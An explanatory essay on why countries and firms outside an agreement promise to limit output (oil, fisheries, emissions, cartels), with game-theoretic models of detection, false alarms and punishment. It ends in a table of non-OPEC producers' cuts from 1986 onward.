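# Voluntary output limits by outsiders to an agreement: whether they last, and how they can be enforced when output is hard to observe

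## Why a country or company outside an agreement would promise to limit its output

A voluntary output commitment is a promise by a country or company to produce, catch, test or train less than it could, when no law or treaty requires it to. Oil exporters have promised to produce less to support the price, fishing nations to limit fishing by their fleets, nuclear powers to stop test explosions, and AI developers to delay training a new model. Some promises support the aim of a formal agreement that the country or company has not joined, while others are made when no agreement is in force. In both cases, the country or company is called a non-member, or outsider.

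Members of an agreement can also call their cuts "voluntary". The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) sets production levels with Russia and several other producers, under the name OPEC+, and its members use the word for extra cuts of their own. Qazinform's *Eight OPEC+ countries announce production adjustment to support market stability* (2026) reports a statement in which eight of them kept "full flexibility" to reverse such cuts, although a ministerial committee monitors them. An outsider has the same flexibility, without a committee to monitor it.

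Economists find outsiders' promises puzzling because of free-riding, which Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, defines as receiving the benefits of a public good without contributing to the costs. When other producers hold back oil, an outsider can sell at the higher price without cutting its own output. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. A promise therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its maker must gain by keeping it, given how others will respond to a breach.

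### What the promise costs and what others can check

Many promises to limit output cost the country or company making them nothing, because they don't require it to give up production or income it would otherwise have had. Suppose a country pumps 1 million barrels of oil a day from ageing fields, and its output will fall to 950,000 next year whatever anyone decides. It can promise to cut output by 50,000 barrels a day and keep that promise without losing anything.

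The value of that promise depends on the baseline, the level of output from which the cut is measured. If the baseline is last year's output, the country has a compliance rate (the delivered cut divided by the promised cut) of 100%, even though it has cut nothing from what it would have produced anyway. Formal limits can also require no cut, if they are set above what a country can sell. EconoTimes' *OPEC+ Keeps December Oil Production Requirements at September 2026 Levels* (2026) cites a Reuters report that most Gulf members were pumping below their targets while the Iran war disrupted exports.

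Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the paper suggests estimating it from either the status quo at signing or a projection of the earlier year-to-year trend, and concedes that both are crude. For the country with the ageing fields, the choice determines whether a fall in output counts as cooperation, and the trend is clearly the better guide.

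A promise to limit output can be unconditional ("we will cut 100,000 barrels") or conditional ("we will cut 100,000 barrels if you cut 2 million"). The conditional form protects its maker from cutting alone. A limit on quantity, such as a ceiling on a year's catch or a moratorium (a declared halt that its maker can usually end at will), restricts how much an actor does. But an actor can keep a promise about conduct, such as using safer nets or testing an AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, without reducing output.

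When checking output, people often confuse whether a quantity is observable with whether it is verifiable. A quantity is observable if others can see it. For example, anyone with satellite pictures can count the tankers leaving an oil port, though extra tankers may carry oil from storage and so prove little about production. A quantity is verifiable if others can prove it to a third party, as a port inspector can by weighing a ship's catch on the quay and signing the record.

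A limit is enforceable only if others can ensure that a violator loses more than it gains, and proof of a breach alone does not achieve that. Barrett's *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), points out that a party injured by a treaty violation can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can compel the offender to appear or to bear the punishment. A later chapter, FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, describes an agreement with a stronger penalty. If a violation occurs and the signatories cannot settle on a remedy, any one of them may give notice, and the whole agreement ends nine months later. Everyone, including the violator, then returns to unrestricted exploitation. The penalty is heavy, but the injured parties suffer it too and may hesitate to impose it.

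### The outsider's sum

An illustrative calculation shows what an outsider stands to gain or lose. The outsider sells 2 million barrels of oil a day at $60 each, and each barrel costs $20 to produce. The world market is 100 million barrels a day, and a 1% fall in supply raises the price by 5%. For comparison, Enerdata's *OPEC+ keeps November 2026 production targets unchanged amid supply disruptions* (2026) gives production targets of 2.7 million barrels a day for Kuwait and 1.6 million for Kazakhstan.

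Suppose the outsider cuts its output from 2 million to 1.9 million barrels a day and no other producer follows. World supply falls by 0.1%, so the price rises by 0.5%, or 30 cents a barrel. The outsider gains $0.57 million a day on the barrels it still sells, but loses its $40 margin on each of the 0.1 million barrels it withholds, or $4 million a day. The loss is about seven times the gain, so the outsider loses money by cutting alone.

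Now suppose the members of an agreement will cut 2 million barrels, but only if the outsider cuts its 0.1 million as well. Supply falls by 2.1% and the price rises by $6.30. The outsider earns $11.97 million more on what it still sells and loses the same $4 million, so it gains about $8 million a day overall. But if the members will cut 2 million barrels whatever the outsider does, the price rises by $6 even if the outsider cuts nothing, and it earns an extra $12 million.

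The promise is therefore profitable only if the others' restraint depends on it, and the outsider will rarely be sure whether it does. If the outsider expects the members to carry out their cut once it joins in, joining is better than free-riding when it sees more than about a one-in-three chance that they would otherwise give up. At one in three, free-riding is a gamble on $12 million or nothing that is worth $8 million on average, the same as the outsider would get for certain by cutting. This threshold varies a lot with how strongly the price responds to supply. If a 1% fall in supply raised the price by only 2%, the joint cut would net the outsider about $0.8 million a day, compared with $4.8 million from free-riding, and it would need to be about 84% sure that the members would give up without its cut.

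The reasoning above applies to a single decision. Producers who interact repeatedly can punish a breach later if they notice it.

### Why coalitions tend to be small or shallow

The same logic limits how many actors will join an agreement. The economist George Stigler remarked that the promoter of a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation." The standard test came later, in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). The paper models an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and choose the price that maximises their joint profit. The firms outside take that price as given and expand output until one more unit would cost more than it earns. They sell more than the members at the same price, so they earn more at every size of cartel.

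It does not follow that every cartel falls apart, because one firm's exit also lowers the price. Write M(k) for the profit of a member when the cartel has k members, and O(k) for the profit of an outsider. The cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

O(k − 1) ≤ M(k)

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

M(k + 1) ≤ O(k)

With a finite number of firms, some cartel always passes both tests. A cartel can start with one firm and add another whenever that firm would earn more by joining. A firm that gains by joining has no reason to leave, so the cartel either stops growing at a size where no firm wants to leave or join, or grows to include the whole industry.

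That stopping point can come very early. In an example with simple demand and cost curves, d'Aspremont and colleagues find that three is the only stable cartel size in any industry of four or more firms. For ten firms, their formulas imply that a cartel of three raises the price about 2% above the competitive level, while a cartel of all ten would raise it by a third. They leave open how far the pattern extends to other demand and cost curves, but conclude that stability generally depends on how much one firm's entry or exit changes the price. If there are so many firms that one exit does not change the price, no cartel is stable.

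Barrett applied the test to environmental treaties, where the public good is a cleaner environment instead of a high price. In the plain version in his FAO report, ten identical countries each benefit from everyone's pollution cuts and pay for their own. Country i's net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total cut, q is the country's own cut, and w and c set the size of the benefit and the cost. Signatories choose the cut that is best for them as a group, and every other country looks after itself. With w = 10 and c = 0.25, the net benefits are these:

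| Signatories | Each signatory | Each outsider | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country is willing to join, since its benefit is 4,600 either way. A fourth is not, because its benefit would fall from 6,200 to 5,600. So the agreement stops at three members and captures about 12% of the possible gain. All ten countries would be far better off if they all joined, but a country that then left would raise its own benefit from 20,000 to 32,600.

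The three stay together because they meet the condition from the oil example. If one leaves, the other two cut output by less, so their restraint depends on that member's. With many members, each departure affects the rest so little that they would carry out only a mild punishment.

Other versions of the model give slightly different numbers. In *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) let the signatories move first, anticipating how outsiders will react. They find that whenever there are more than four countries, there is a single stable agreement, with two, three or four signatories. In *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately*, Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2022) summarize earlier findings that only small coalitions are stable when countries move simultaneously, and that larger ones become stable when signatories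 lead but improve welfare very little. Nordhaus calls this pattern the "small coalition paradox". His explanation is that each new member raises the effort required of every member, which increases the reward for leaving.

The record of real treaties looks better than this. Scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young found that states mostly comply with their agreements, with little enforcement, and attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or events beyond a government's control. Downs and colleagues answer that states choose which treaties to sign, and pick ones they can keep without much effort. In their numerical example of a tariff treaty, a brief punishment is enough to sustain a 5% reduction, but no punishment can sustain a reduction much beyond 37%. A high compliance rate is therefore almost no evidence that states would keep demanding promises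 unless it is compared with what they would have done without the treaty, although the objection does not show that they would break such promises.

Because the countries in these models are identical, the models can't show which three should sign when each would rather be one of the seven outside. Barrett thinks real differences between countries ease this problem, since some gain more from joining than others, but the differences also make the outcome harder to predict. The stability test also assumes that a country thinking of leaving considers only how the remaining members would immediately adjust, and ignores any wider collapse of the agreement that its exit might set off. Countries that look further ahead have less reason to leave.

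### Why some outsiders promise all the same

The simplest motive is that a large enough outsider can gain by cutting output alone. In the oil example, a producer gives up $40 for each barrel it withholds and raises the price of every other barrel by three millionths of a dollar, so a small cut made alone breaks even only for a producer selling about 13 million barrels a day. Enerdata puts the November 2026 targets of Saudi Arabia and Russia at 10.5 and 9.9 million, so on these assumptions not even they would cut alone. Smaller outsiders can have reason to act alone on climate. In Nordhaus's basic model, a country acting purely for itself sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon times its own share of world output. A country with a fifth of the world economy would therefore go a fifth of the way to the efficient price without a treaty. But it would do so without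 promising anything, so a promise to do it would require no sacrifice.

Fear of retaliation can persuade an outsider to limit its output when its size gives it no reason to. Nordhaus distinguishes internal penalties, where the others stop cooperating on the matter in hand, from external ones, which come from some other relationship such as trade. In his proposed Climate Club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-participants. By his calculations, a fairly low tariff brings in most countries as long as the agreed price is no more than $50 a ton. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) proposes an arrangement closer to an outsider's promise, in which countries in a second tier avoid the tariff by pricing carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average. The first tier then does more than it otherwise would, because raising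 its own price also raises the second tier's. In Iverson's model, the first tier consists of only the United States and the European Union, and worldwide emission cuts are four and a half times what uncoordinated countries would make. The dependence is the same as in the oil example, except that here the rules set it, and the arrangement so far exists only in a model.

Members can also pay an outsider to limit its output. When the outsider in the example cuts 0.1 million barrels alone, it loses a net $3.43 million a day. A group of members selling 30 million barrels gains $9 million from the same 30-cent price rise, and could more than cover the outsider's loss. Barrett's example is biological diversity, where the costs of conservation fall mainly on countries with tropical rain forest and the benefits go largely to rich countries. He also notes that each beneficiary would prefer that another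 paid, so the free-riding problem recurs among the payers.

Reputation is the motive that scholars of international relations have relied on most. Downs and Jones report that these scholars and international lawyers have long argued that concern for reputation helps make states keep their agreements, and they describe it as central to the leading theory of how states cooperate without a central authority. A promise to limit output may earn an outsider trust in later negotiations. But an audience that cannot tell whether a promise requires sacrifice will reward it either way, and a promise that requires none is easier to make.

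Companies may also promise to limit output to head off regulation. Suppose a proposed law would cost a firm $100 million, and the firm puts the chance of its passing at 30%. If a public promise to limit output reduces that chance to 10%, the promise is worth up to $20 million to the firm, whether or not any competitor does the same. The firm has this reason to keep its promise only as long as legislators might act.

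### Why promise from outside instead of joining

A country or company with one of these motives could often join the agreement instead. Staying out lets it choose its own quantity, baseline and end date, and avoid the members' monitoring and penalties. But many countries outlaw cartel agreements between firms, as the FAO report notes, so a company that wants to limit its output may have no lawful agreement to join and may only be able to announce a limit of its own.

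A government may also stay outside a cartel to keep its output steady. In *OPEC and the international oil market*, Noguera and Pecchecnino (2007) examined why large exporters such as Mexico, Russia, Oman and Angola had not joined OPEC, which then produced about 40% of the world's oil. They argue that OPEC steers the market by changing its members' quotas, which makes members' production less stable and in turn disrupts jobs, suppliers and public budgets. A government that wants steady output therefore does better outside, where it can sell at cartel prices without a quota. Among 30 exporters between 1999 and 2003, most OPEC members were in the more volatile half. On their index of oil output, the standard deviation was 2.1 for Russia and 4.4 for Mexico, compared with 9.8 for Saudi Arabia and 10.4 for Kuwait. The data cover only five years, and Indonesia is an exception, since it was a member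 and had the second-steadiest output on the list. Still, the explanation fits a government that will accept one modest cut, whose size and length it chooses, but does not want to adjust production every time a cartel meets.

An outsider gains from promising to limit its output only if others make their own restraint depend on that promise. They have less reason to do so if the outsider can drop the promise without notice or break it without their finding out.

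## When it pays to keep a promise that others can only partly observe

A producer that decides every year whether to keep its promise has more at stake than one year's gain or loss, because a breach now may end the others' restraint in later years. The more likely the others are to notice a breach, the more this risk deters the producer. A short calculation shows how likely detection must be for it to keep its promise.

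### The condition for keeping the promise

Let g be the extra amount a producer earns in one period by cheating, and l the amount it loses in each later period once cooperation ends. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that the others notice a breach in a given period and respond to it. Let d be the weight the producer puts on the next period compared with this one. A producer with d = 0.9 values $100 next period as much as $90 now.

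Suppose that cooperation ends for good once the others detect a breach. Cheating for one period brings in g immediately. With probability p it also costs l in the next period, the one after that, and so on forever. That endless loss is worth l(d + d² + d³ + …) today, which equals ld/(1 − d). Keeping the promise pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

pld/(1 − d) ≥ g

Solving for d gives the threshold:

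d ≥ g/(g + pl)

If cheating for one period does not pay, cheating for several periods does not pay either, because the producer faces the same choice at the start of each period.

Suppose a producer earns 10 per period if it restrains output, 14 if it cheats, and 6 once cooperation breaks down. The gain from cheating (g) and the loss in each period after a breakdown (l) are then both 4. Whether the producer keeps its promise depends on d, the weight it gives next period's earnings relative to this period's. If the others always notice a breach, it keeps its promise when d is at least 0.50. If they notice half the time, d must be at least 0.67, and if they notice one time in ten, at least 0.91.

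These numbers are easier to judge as interest rates. If the producer discounts the future at a rate r per period, so that d = 1/(1 + r), the condition becomes r ≤ pl/g. Since g and l are equal here, restraint holds as long as the discount rate is no higher than the probability of detection. With yearly decisions and an even chance of detection, that allows any rate up to 50%, far higher than most businesses would use. With a 10% chance of detection, the limit is 10%, which leaves little margin. A minister who has a 20% chance of losing office each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a d of only 0.76 when the interest rate is 5%. An even chance of detection is enough to restrain this minister, but a 10% chance is not.

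The number of producers matters too. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on private cartels, sets out a simple model in which a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole industry's monopoly profit for one period. If profits then fall to zero, two firms can sustain a cartel when d is at least 0.5, while ten firms need a d of at least 0.9. This is because each of the ten has a smaller share of future profit to lose by cheating, but can still take the whole industry's profit for one period.

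The threshold formula assumes that the gains and losses are the same in every period, that a small breach is as easy to detect as a large one, and that the others find out before the next period begins. If they find out later, the loss also starts later and the threshold rises. The formula also assumes that there is no known last period. If everyone knew that cooperation would stop after year five, nobody would have anything to lose by cheating in year five. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back in year four, and so on back to the start. A promise with a fixed end date is therefore weaker, unless people expect its maker to renew it. The formula also requires the others to be willing to abandon their own restraint after a breach, even though that costs them money as well.

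In practice, the gain from cheating rises and falls with the market. Levenstein and Suslow describe a model by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner in which cartels struggle during booms, even though firms see everything their rivals do, because undercutting is then more profitable. In the example above, suppose a boom doubles g to 8 for one period and leaves the later losses at 4. With an even chance of detection, the threshold in that period rises from 0.67 to 0.80. A cartel can respond by setting a lower price, which requires less restraint from its members, until the boom has passed.

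### False alarms

The others may also believe that they have detected a breach when there was none. Let q be the probability of such a false alarm in a period when the producer has kept its promise, and let p now be the total chance that a period of cheating ends cooperation. Write V for the value of continued cooperation to an honest producer, over and above what it would get after a breakdown. It receives l more this period, and cooperation survives to the next period with probability 1 − q:

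V = l + d(1 − q)V, so V = l/(1 − d(1 − q))

Cheating raises the chance of losing that value from q to p. The promise is worth keeping if d(p − q)V ≥ g, which works out as:

d ≥ g/[g(1 − q) + l(p − q)]

When g and l are equal, the threshold is 1/(1 + p − 2q). For the example it takes these values:

| | q = 0 | q = 0.02 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.10 | q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
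| p = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.77 | none |
| p = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | none | none | none |

"None" means that no amount of patience is enough. This happens once q reaches half of p, because d would then have to be 1 or more. False alarms make honesty less valuable, because cooperation will eventually end even if a producer is honest, and they narrow the difference between the outcomes for an honest producer and a cheat. The limit of one half applies when g and l are equal. In general, q must stay below pl/(g + l), so if a breakdown costs twice as much per period as cheating gains, the false-alarm rate only has to stay below two-thirds of p.

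A 5% false-alarm rate hardly matters when the others see almost every breach, but it makes cooperation impossible when they see only one in ten. The rate at which outsiders would wrongly accuse an honest producer therefore matters just as much as the rate at which they would catch a cheat. A more sensitive test for cheating usually raises both rates.

### Inferring a breach from its effects

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) uses a dice game to explain the problem. A player who would expect to lose 30% of rounds but loses 20 of 50 may have been unlucky or may be playing with an unfair die. The same proportion of losses over more rounds is harder to put down to luck. With a fair die, the player would lose at least 20 of 50 rounds about 8% of the time, at least 40 of 100 about 2% of the time, and at least 400 of 1,000 less than once in a billion games.

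*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) examines how a cartel can police an agreed price when each firm can secretly offer discounts. If rivals have a 1% chance of detecting any one discount, the chance that they detect at least one of n discounts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63% for discounts to 100 customers and almost 100% for 1,000. Stigler therefore expected firms to cheat on sales to a few large buyers and keep to the agreed price with small ones. By the same arithmetic, breaking an output promise is easier to detect when it takes hundreds of separate acts than when it takes one.

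A firm can notice that it is losing customers even if it never hears of a rival's discount. Some customers change supplier for ordinary reasons, so the firm has to judge whether it has lost more than chance would explain. Stigler calculated how much a price-cutter could sell before its rivals became suspicious. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and a 90% chance that a buyer stays with its usual seller, the price-cutter can gain sales worth 5.4% of its average sales from each rival, or about 50% in total. If the nine rivals pool their records, the total falls to about 29%. Pooling has a weakness, since one of the firms contributing figures may also be cutting prices.

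Stigler thought that fixing each firm's market share was probably the most efficient way to prevent secret discounts. If the cartel also inspects output and makes firms that exceed their quotas compensate those that fall short, a firm gains nothing by cheating. Where detection is slow or incomplete, a cartel has to keep its price not much above the competitive one to reduce the gain from cheating.

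A more modest promise is easier to sustain under the threshold formula because a producer that holds back slightly from its own best output gives up very little, while each further cut takes away more than the last. Suppose that halving the restraint in the example cuts the gain from cheating to a quarter, from 4 to 1, and the loss from breakdown to a half, from 4 to 2. With a one-in-ten chance of detection and no false alarms, the threshold then falls from 0.91 to 0.83. Poor monitoring may therefore reduce how much restraint a producer promises without ending the promise, and the compliance rate alone would not show this.

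Stigler's own evidence was thin. In American steel sales in 1939, average discounts from the list price ranged from 0.9% to 8.8% depending on the product, and were largest for products whose prices varied most between buyers. Stigler took the variation as a sign that sellers knew little about each other's prices. But discounts to some buyers also make prices vary, so the pattern only weakly supports his explanation. He called the evidence as a whole fairly favourable but not strong.

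### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that a cartel could in principle police itself even when demand is uncertain, whereas Stigler had expected secret cheating to break cartels up. In their model, members see the market price but not each other's output, so when the price falls, they can't tell whether customers are buying less or a member is selling more. They restrict output as long as the price stays above a certain level. If it drops below that level, they all compete for a number of periods and then cooperate again.

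If this arrangement works, nobody cheats, and every price war follows an unexpected fall in demand. The members can infer this, yet they still have to go through with the price war. If they forgave a low price on the grounds that nobody cheats, each member would be free to overproduce and blame the result on weak demand. Levenstein and Suslow point out that a cartel that keeps collapsing and re-forming may therefore be working as its members intended, although the same pattern would appear if it were failing.

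A temporary punishment wastes less than a permanent breakdown. In the running example, let d be 0.9, p 0.5 and q 0.1. Without false alarms, cooperation would be worth 40 more to each producer than permanent breakdown. With a 10% false-alarm rate and a permanent breakdown after any alarm, it is worth only 21 more. A five-period price war, the shortest that deters cheating, raises that gain to 29. Even the best of these arrangements loses more than a quarter of the gain honest producers could earn if they could see each other's output.

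The timing of information matters when partners can observe each other only imperfectly. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes that might seem to help cooperation: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and quicker reporting of accumulated information. All three have the same effect when observation is perfect. When it is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps, but shorter periods and quicker reporting make cooperation harder if the interest rate is already small.

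Suppose, as in the dice game, that an honest producer's figures look suspicious in 30% of weeks and a cheat's in 40%. If the others react to every suspicious week, q is 0.3 and p is 0.4, and no amount of patience makes it worthwhile to keep the promise. Now suppose they wait for 50 weeks and react only if 20 or more of them look suspicious. An honest producer then has about an 8% chance of setting off a false alarm, while a producer that cheats all year has a 55% chance of being caught. Cheating all year is then profitable only if the yearly interest rate is above about 38%. Cheating in just one week is harder to detect, but it is also unprofitable if the rate is below about 16%, provided that the producer can't see the running count. Waiting makes each decision to punish more accurate, but it also leaves a breach unanswered for months, which is a serious drawback if the damage is irreversible.

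### Why self-reported figures can help

Cartel members who can't see each other's sales can ask each other to report them, but a firm that cheats has a reason to lie. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, found conditions in which firms report their sales truthfully, even though each firm's prices and quantities are private. The firms then pay one another based on the reports. Harrington and Skrzypacz developed the model to explain how cartels in citric acid, vitamins and the feed additive lysine had worked.

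Harrington and Skrzypacz recount that in the lysine cartel, the Japanese producer Ajinomoto and the Korean producer Sewon wanted to give each firm its own territory, but the American company Archer Daniels Midland persuaded them to adopt sales quotas instead. The members could enforce these quotas only if they knew how much each firm had sold.

Levenstein and Suslow describe how quotas of this kind worked in the citric acid cartel, which fixed prices from 1991 to 1995. Members shared sales figures every month and compared totals at the end of the year. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from a company that had sold less. If a firm exceeds its quota by 100 tonnes and earns $500 on each, it gives back most of that gain when it has to buy 100 tonnes from a rival instead of producing them. Because the payment goes to another member, a mistaken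 penalty costs the cartel as a whole nothing, whereas a price war costs every member money. OPEC+ applies the same principle when it asks members that have overproduced for compensation plans.

A firm that has to pay when its reported sales are high has a reason to understate them. For it to report truthfully, a low figure must also have some disadvantage, such as making the cartel more likely to break up when the members' combined figures look too low. *Facilitating collusion by exchanging non-verifiable sales reports* makes the related argument that firms can use reports nobody can check to reallocate market shares after an unexpected swing in sales, which reduces their need for price wars. The argument holds even if the true figures come out later.

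Unverified reports can also help because others can compare them. Suppose two firms' sales rise and fall together with demand when both charge the agreed price. If one secretly cuts its price, its sales rise while its rival's fall, so it can no longer use its own sales to estimate its rival's. It then doesn't know what false figure would fit with the rival's report, and a lie is likely to show up as a mismatch. This method needs at least two reports on related quantities, which AI developers' reports on their own training may not provide.

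Cartel members may be able to detect cheating even if they see only industry totals. With two firms, each can subtract its own sales from the total to learn the other's. With more than two, a firm whose share has shrunk unusually can infer that somebody has cheated, and the members can punish everyone without knowing who it was. Competition authorities usually allow firms to exchange totals because they expect a cartel to struggle if it can't tell which member cheated. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) examines that reasoning in a model based on Stigler's. Levenstein and Suslow report that most members of a European cartonboard cartel sent regular figures on orders, production, sales and capacity to a Swiss company called Fides, which returned only the combined data.

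### How long private cartels have lasted

Many cartels have survived for years despite the incentive to cheat. In the large samples that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, though many cartels broke up within a year and some lasted for decades. In 19 industries with detailed case studies, they counted 50 separate cartels, with a median life of six years and a mean of 14. They warn against reading too much into these numbers because prosecutors selected some of the samples, historians tend to study cartels with long or eventful histories, and a cartel that exists on paper may have little effect on prices.

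Cheating ended only three of the 50 cartels in the case studies, while disputes over the terms ended about a quarter and the arrival of new competitors ended just over a third. In the larger samples, "cheating and disagreement" accounted for between 24% and 59% of endings, but those figures do not separate secret breaches from open quarrels about quotas. The share ended by new competitors suggests that producers outside a cartel are often a greater threat to it than its own members, which gives the cartel good reason to want a promise from those outsiders.

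Detection may still matter despite the low figure for cheating. Cartels that lasted often put a lot of effort into monitoring, and those that couldn't monitor their members may have failed too early to leave any records. Levenstein and Suslow think successful cartels invest so heavily in organisation that cheating becomes a secondary issue. Seven of the 19 industries used a joint sales agency, which sells for all the members and leaves them little opportunity to offer secret discounts. Most of the seven were among the more successful industries. The American railway cartels of the late nineteenth century did much worse. Their agreements generally lasted two to five years before secret cheating or new competition ended them.

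Real cartels have also used price wars less than Green and Porter's model would suggest. When members of the Sugar Institute, an association of American refiners, broke its rules, the others mostly ignored the breach or matched it. The Institute also acted as a kind of court where accused firms could try to prove their innocence. That procedure reduces false alarms, and the threshold formula suggests that this can help as much as catching more cheats. In the bromine industry, firms that violated an international price agreement usually negotiated a payment to the others. Levenstein and Suslow also cite an earlier study by Suslow that found that cartels with their own penalties lasted significantly longer.

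The bromine cartel also shows that a promise can fail once the threat of punishment disappears. The American company Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain markets to German producers. When the world war cut off the Germans' exports, they could no longer retaliate, and Dow began selling in those markets as soon as this became clear. In the formula, the loss from a breach had fallen to almost nothing, so Dow had little reason to hold back.

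Levenstein and Suslow excluded cartels run by states, such as OPEC, because governments have political as well as commercial aims and different means of enforcement. Their figures are therefore limited evidence about countries. But many of the older international cartels resembled a government making a voluntary promise in one important respect, because their agreements were legal but no court would enforce them.

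### What an outsider's promise lacks

In the earlier oil example, the outsider gains about $4 million a day by cheating while the members of the agreement cut output, and loses about $8 million a day if they stop cutting. Ignoring false alarms, the formula gives a threshold of 0.33 if detection is certain and 0.83 if the chance of detection is one in ten. On these numbers, the promise looks easier to sustain than in the example of 10, 14 and 6.

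But the calculation assumes that the members would end their own cut in response to a breach. Suppose they sell 30 million barrels a day and have the same costs as the outsider. By withholding 2 million barrels, they raise the price from $60 to $66 and their combined profit from $1,200 million a day to $1,288 million, even if the outsider has broken its promise. They would have to give up $88 million a day to reduce the outsider's profit by $12 million, so they might well notice the breach and do nothing. If they detect half of all breaches and respond to a fifth of those they detect, p is only 0.1. The threat is more believable if the members' own agreement is so fragile that some of them would abandon it if they saw an outsider cheat.

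Cartel members can reduce this problem by agreeing on penalties in advance. A fine or a forced purchase can be proportional to the breach and costs the other members little to impose. An outsider has accepted no such penalties, so the members may have to choose between an expensive response and none, unless they have leverage over it through another relationship, such as trade.

An outsider has not given anyone the right to inspect its records or facilities, so the chance of detecting a breach depends on what others can infer from prices, shipments and other evidence visible from outside. This evidence is poor and will sometimes suggest a breach when there was none, and an honest outsider may have no forum like the Sugar Institute in which to clear its name. Publishing its figures helps only to the extent that others believe them or can check them against another source.

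Outsiders also usually have no compensation scheme for missed targets. Under such a scheme, a cartel member that sells too much one year can make up for it the next, so an accident or an unexpected rise in demand need not end the agreement. An outsider that misses its target can promise a larger cut next year, but nobody has settled how much larger it should be or who should benefit.

An outsider could supply some of these tools itself. It could hire an independent auditor, commit to a formula for making up any excess output, or deposit money that it would forfeit after a proven breach. These steps would make its promise more believable, but they would also take away much of the flexibility it gained by staying outside the agreement.

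## Oil producers outside OPEC that cut on their own word, 1986–2020

Producers outside OPEC promised to hold back oil in four periods of low prices: after the collapse of 1986, in 1998–99, in the winter of 2001–02 and in 2020. Other countries could check these promises fairly well, because they can usually estimate a country's oil production and exports within weeks. Norway took part in all four periods without joining OPEC. It kept one promise almost exactly, but another probably included cuts that did not reduce actual output. Russia promised to reduce its exports at the start of 2002, but they rose.

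### The threat of a price war

In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia cut output to support the price of oil. High prices drew in competitors and reduced OPEC's share of the market. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *OPEC's fading market power* traces this pattern through OPEC's history. In late 1985, Saudi Arabia raised output to win back customers. Brent crude, the North Sea benchmark, fell from $30.50 a barrel in December 1985 to $9.60 in August 1986, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's deal is 1986 revisited*.

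A price war hurts every exporter, but the producer with the lowest costs can bear it longest. At $10 a barrel, a country that produces oil for $5 a barrel makes a small profit, while one that produces it for $12 loses money. When prices fell again in 1998, an analyst quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Historic OPEC/non-OPEC accord puts brakes on oil price plunge* (1998) thought prices could stay at $10 to $12 long enough to damage some producers' economies, and that Saudi Arabia was willing to inflict that damage. Saudi Arabia's conduct in 1986 made the threat believable.

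In November 2001, OPEC offered to cut output by 1.5 million barrels a day from January, but only if Russia, Norway, Mexico and Oman together cut 500,000. Inter Press Service reported that Russia first offered 30,000 barrels a day, then 50,000, and agreed to 150,000 only after OPEC threatened a price war. OPEC put off its final decision until 28 December, when it had the outsiders' promises. These came to 462,500 barrels a day, including a small contribution from Angola. OPEC went ahead even though this was less than it had asked for.

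Fear of low prices does not fully explain which producers promised to cut output. Britain faced the same price collapse in 1986 but refused to restrict production, and Norway refused at first too. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Oil prices slump* (2019), Kåre Willoch's centre-right government rejected OPEC's request that spring, then lost office in May in a dispute over petrol prices. Gro Harlem Brundtland's Labour government reversed the policy.

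Some outsiders also got other producers to cut in return. *The Mexican, Saudi, and Venezuelan connection*, Lajous's memoir of his time as head of Mexico's state oil company Pemex, describes secret talks in March 1998 in which Saudi Arabia proposed to match the combined cuts of Mexico and Venezuela. Mexico promised 100,000 barrels a day, Venezuela 200,000 and Saudi Arabia 300,000. Each barrel Mexico withheld was therefore supposed to take two off the market. This kind of conditional restraint makes a cut profitable in the earlier oil example.

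Norway's government also saw little point in cutting alone. It believed that unilateral measures would have little or no effect and that cooperation with other producers was important, according to a 1999 parliamentary committee report, *Innstilling fra energi- og miljøkomiteen om tillegg til St.meld. nr. 46 (1997-98)*. A Statistics Norway paper, *What are the options for non-OPEC producing countries?* (1987), had described such cooperation as a kind of insurance against the breakdown of OPEC.

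### What the outsiders promised and delivered

The table lists the main promises, with sizes in barrels a day. Percentages in the last column are compliance rates measured from each country's own baseline.

| Promise | Size | Baseline | Term | Stated conditions or context | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1986 | 90,000 (10% of exports) | Exports | November–December | OPEC keeps its own limits | Oil went into storage; no production cut |
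| Norway, 1987–90 | 80,000 (7.5%), then 5% in 1990 | Companies' planned output | February–June 1987, extended to June 1990 | OPEC keeps its December 1986 agreement | Probably less than 7.5% |
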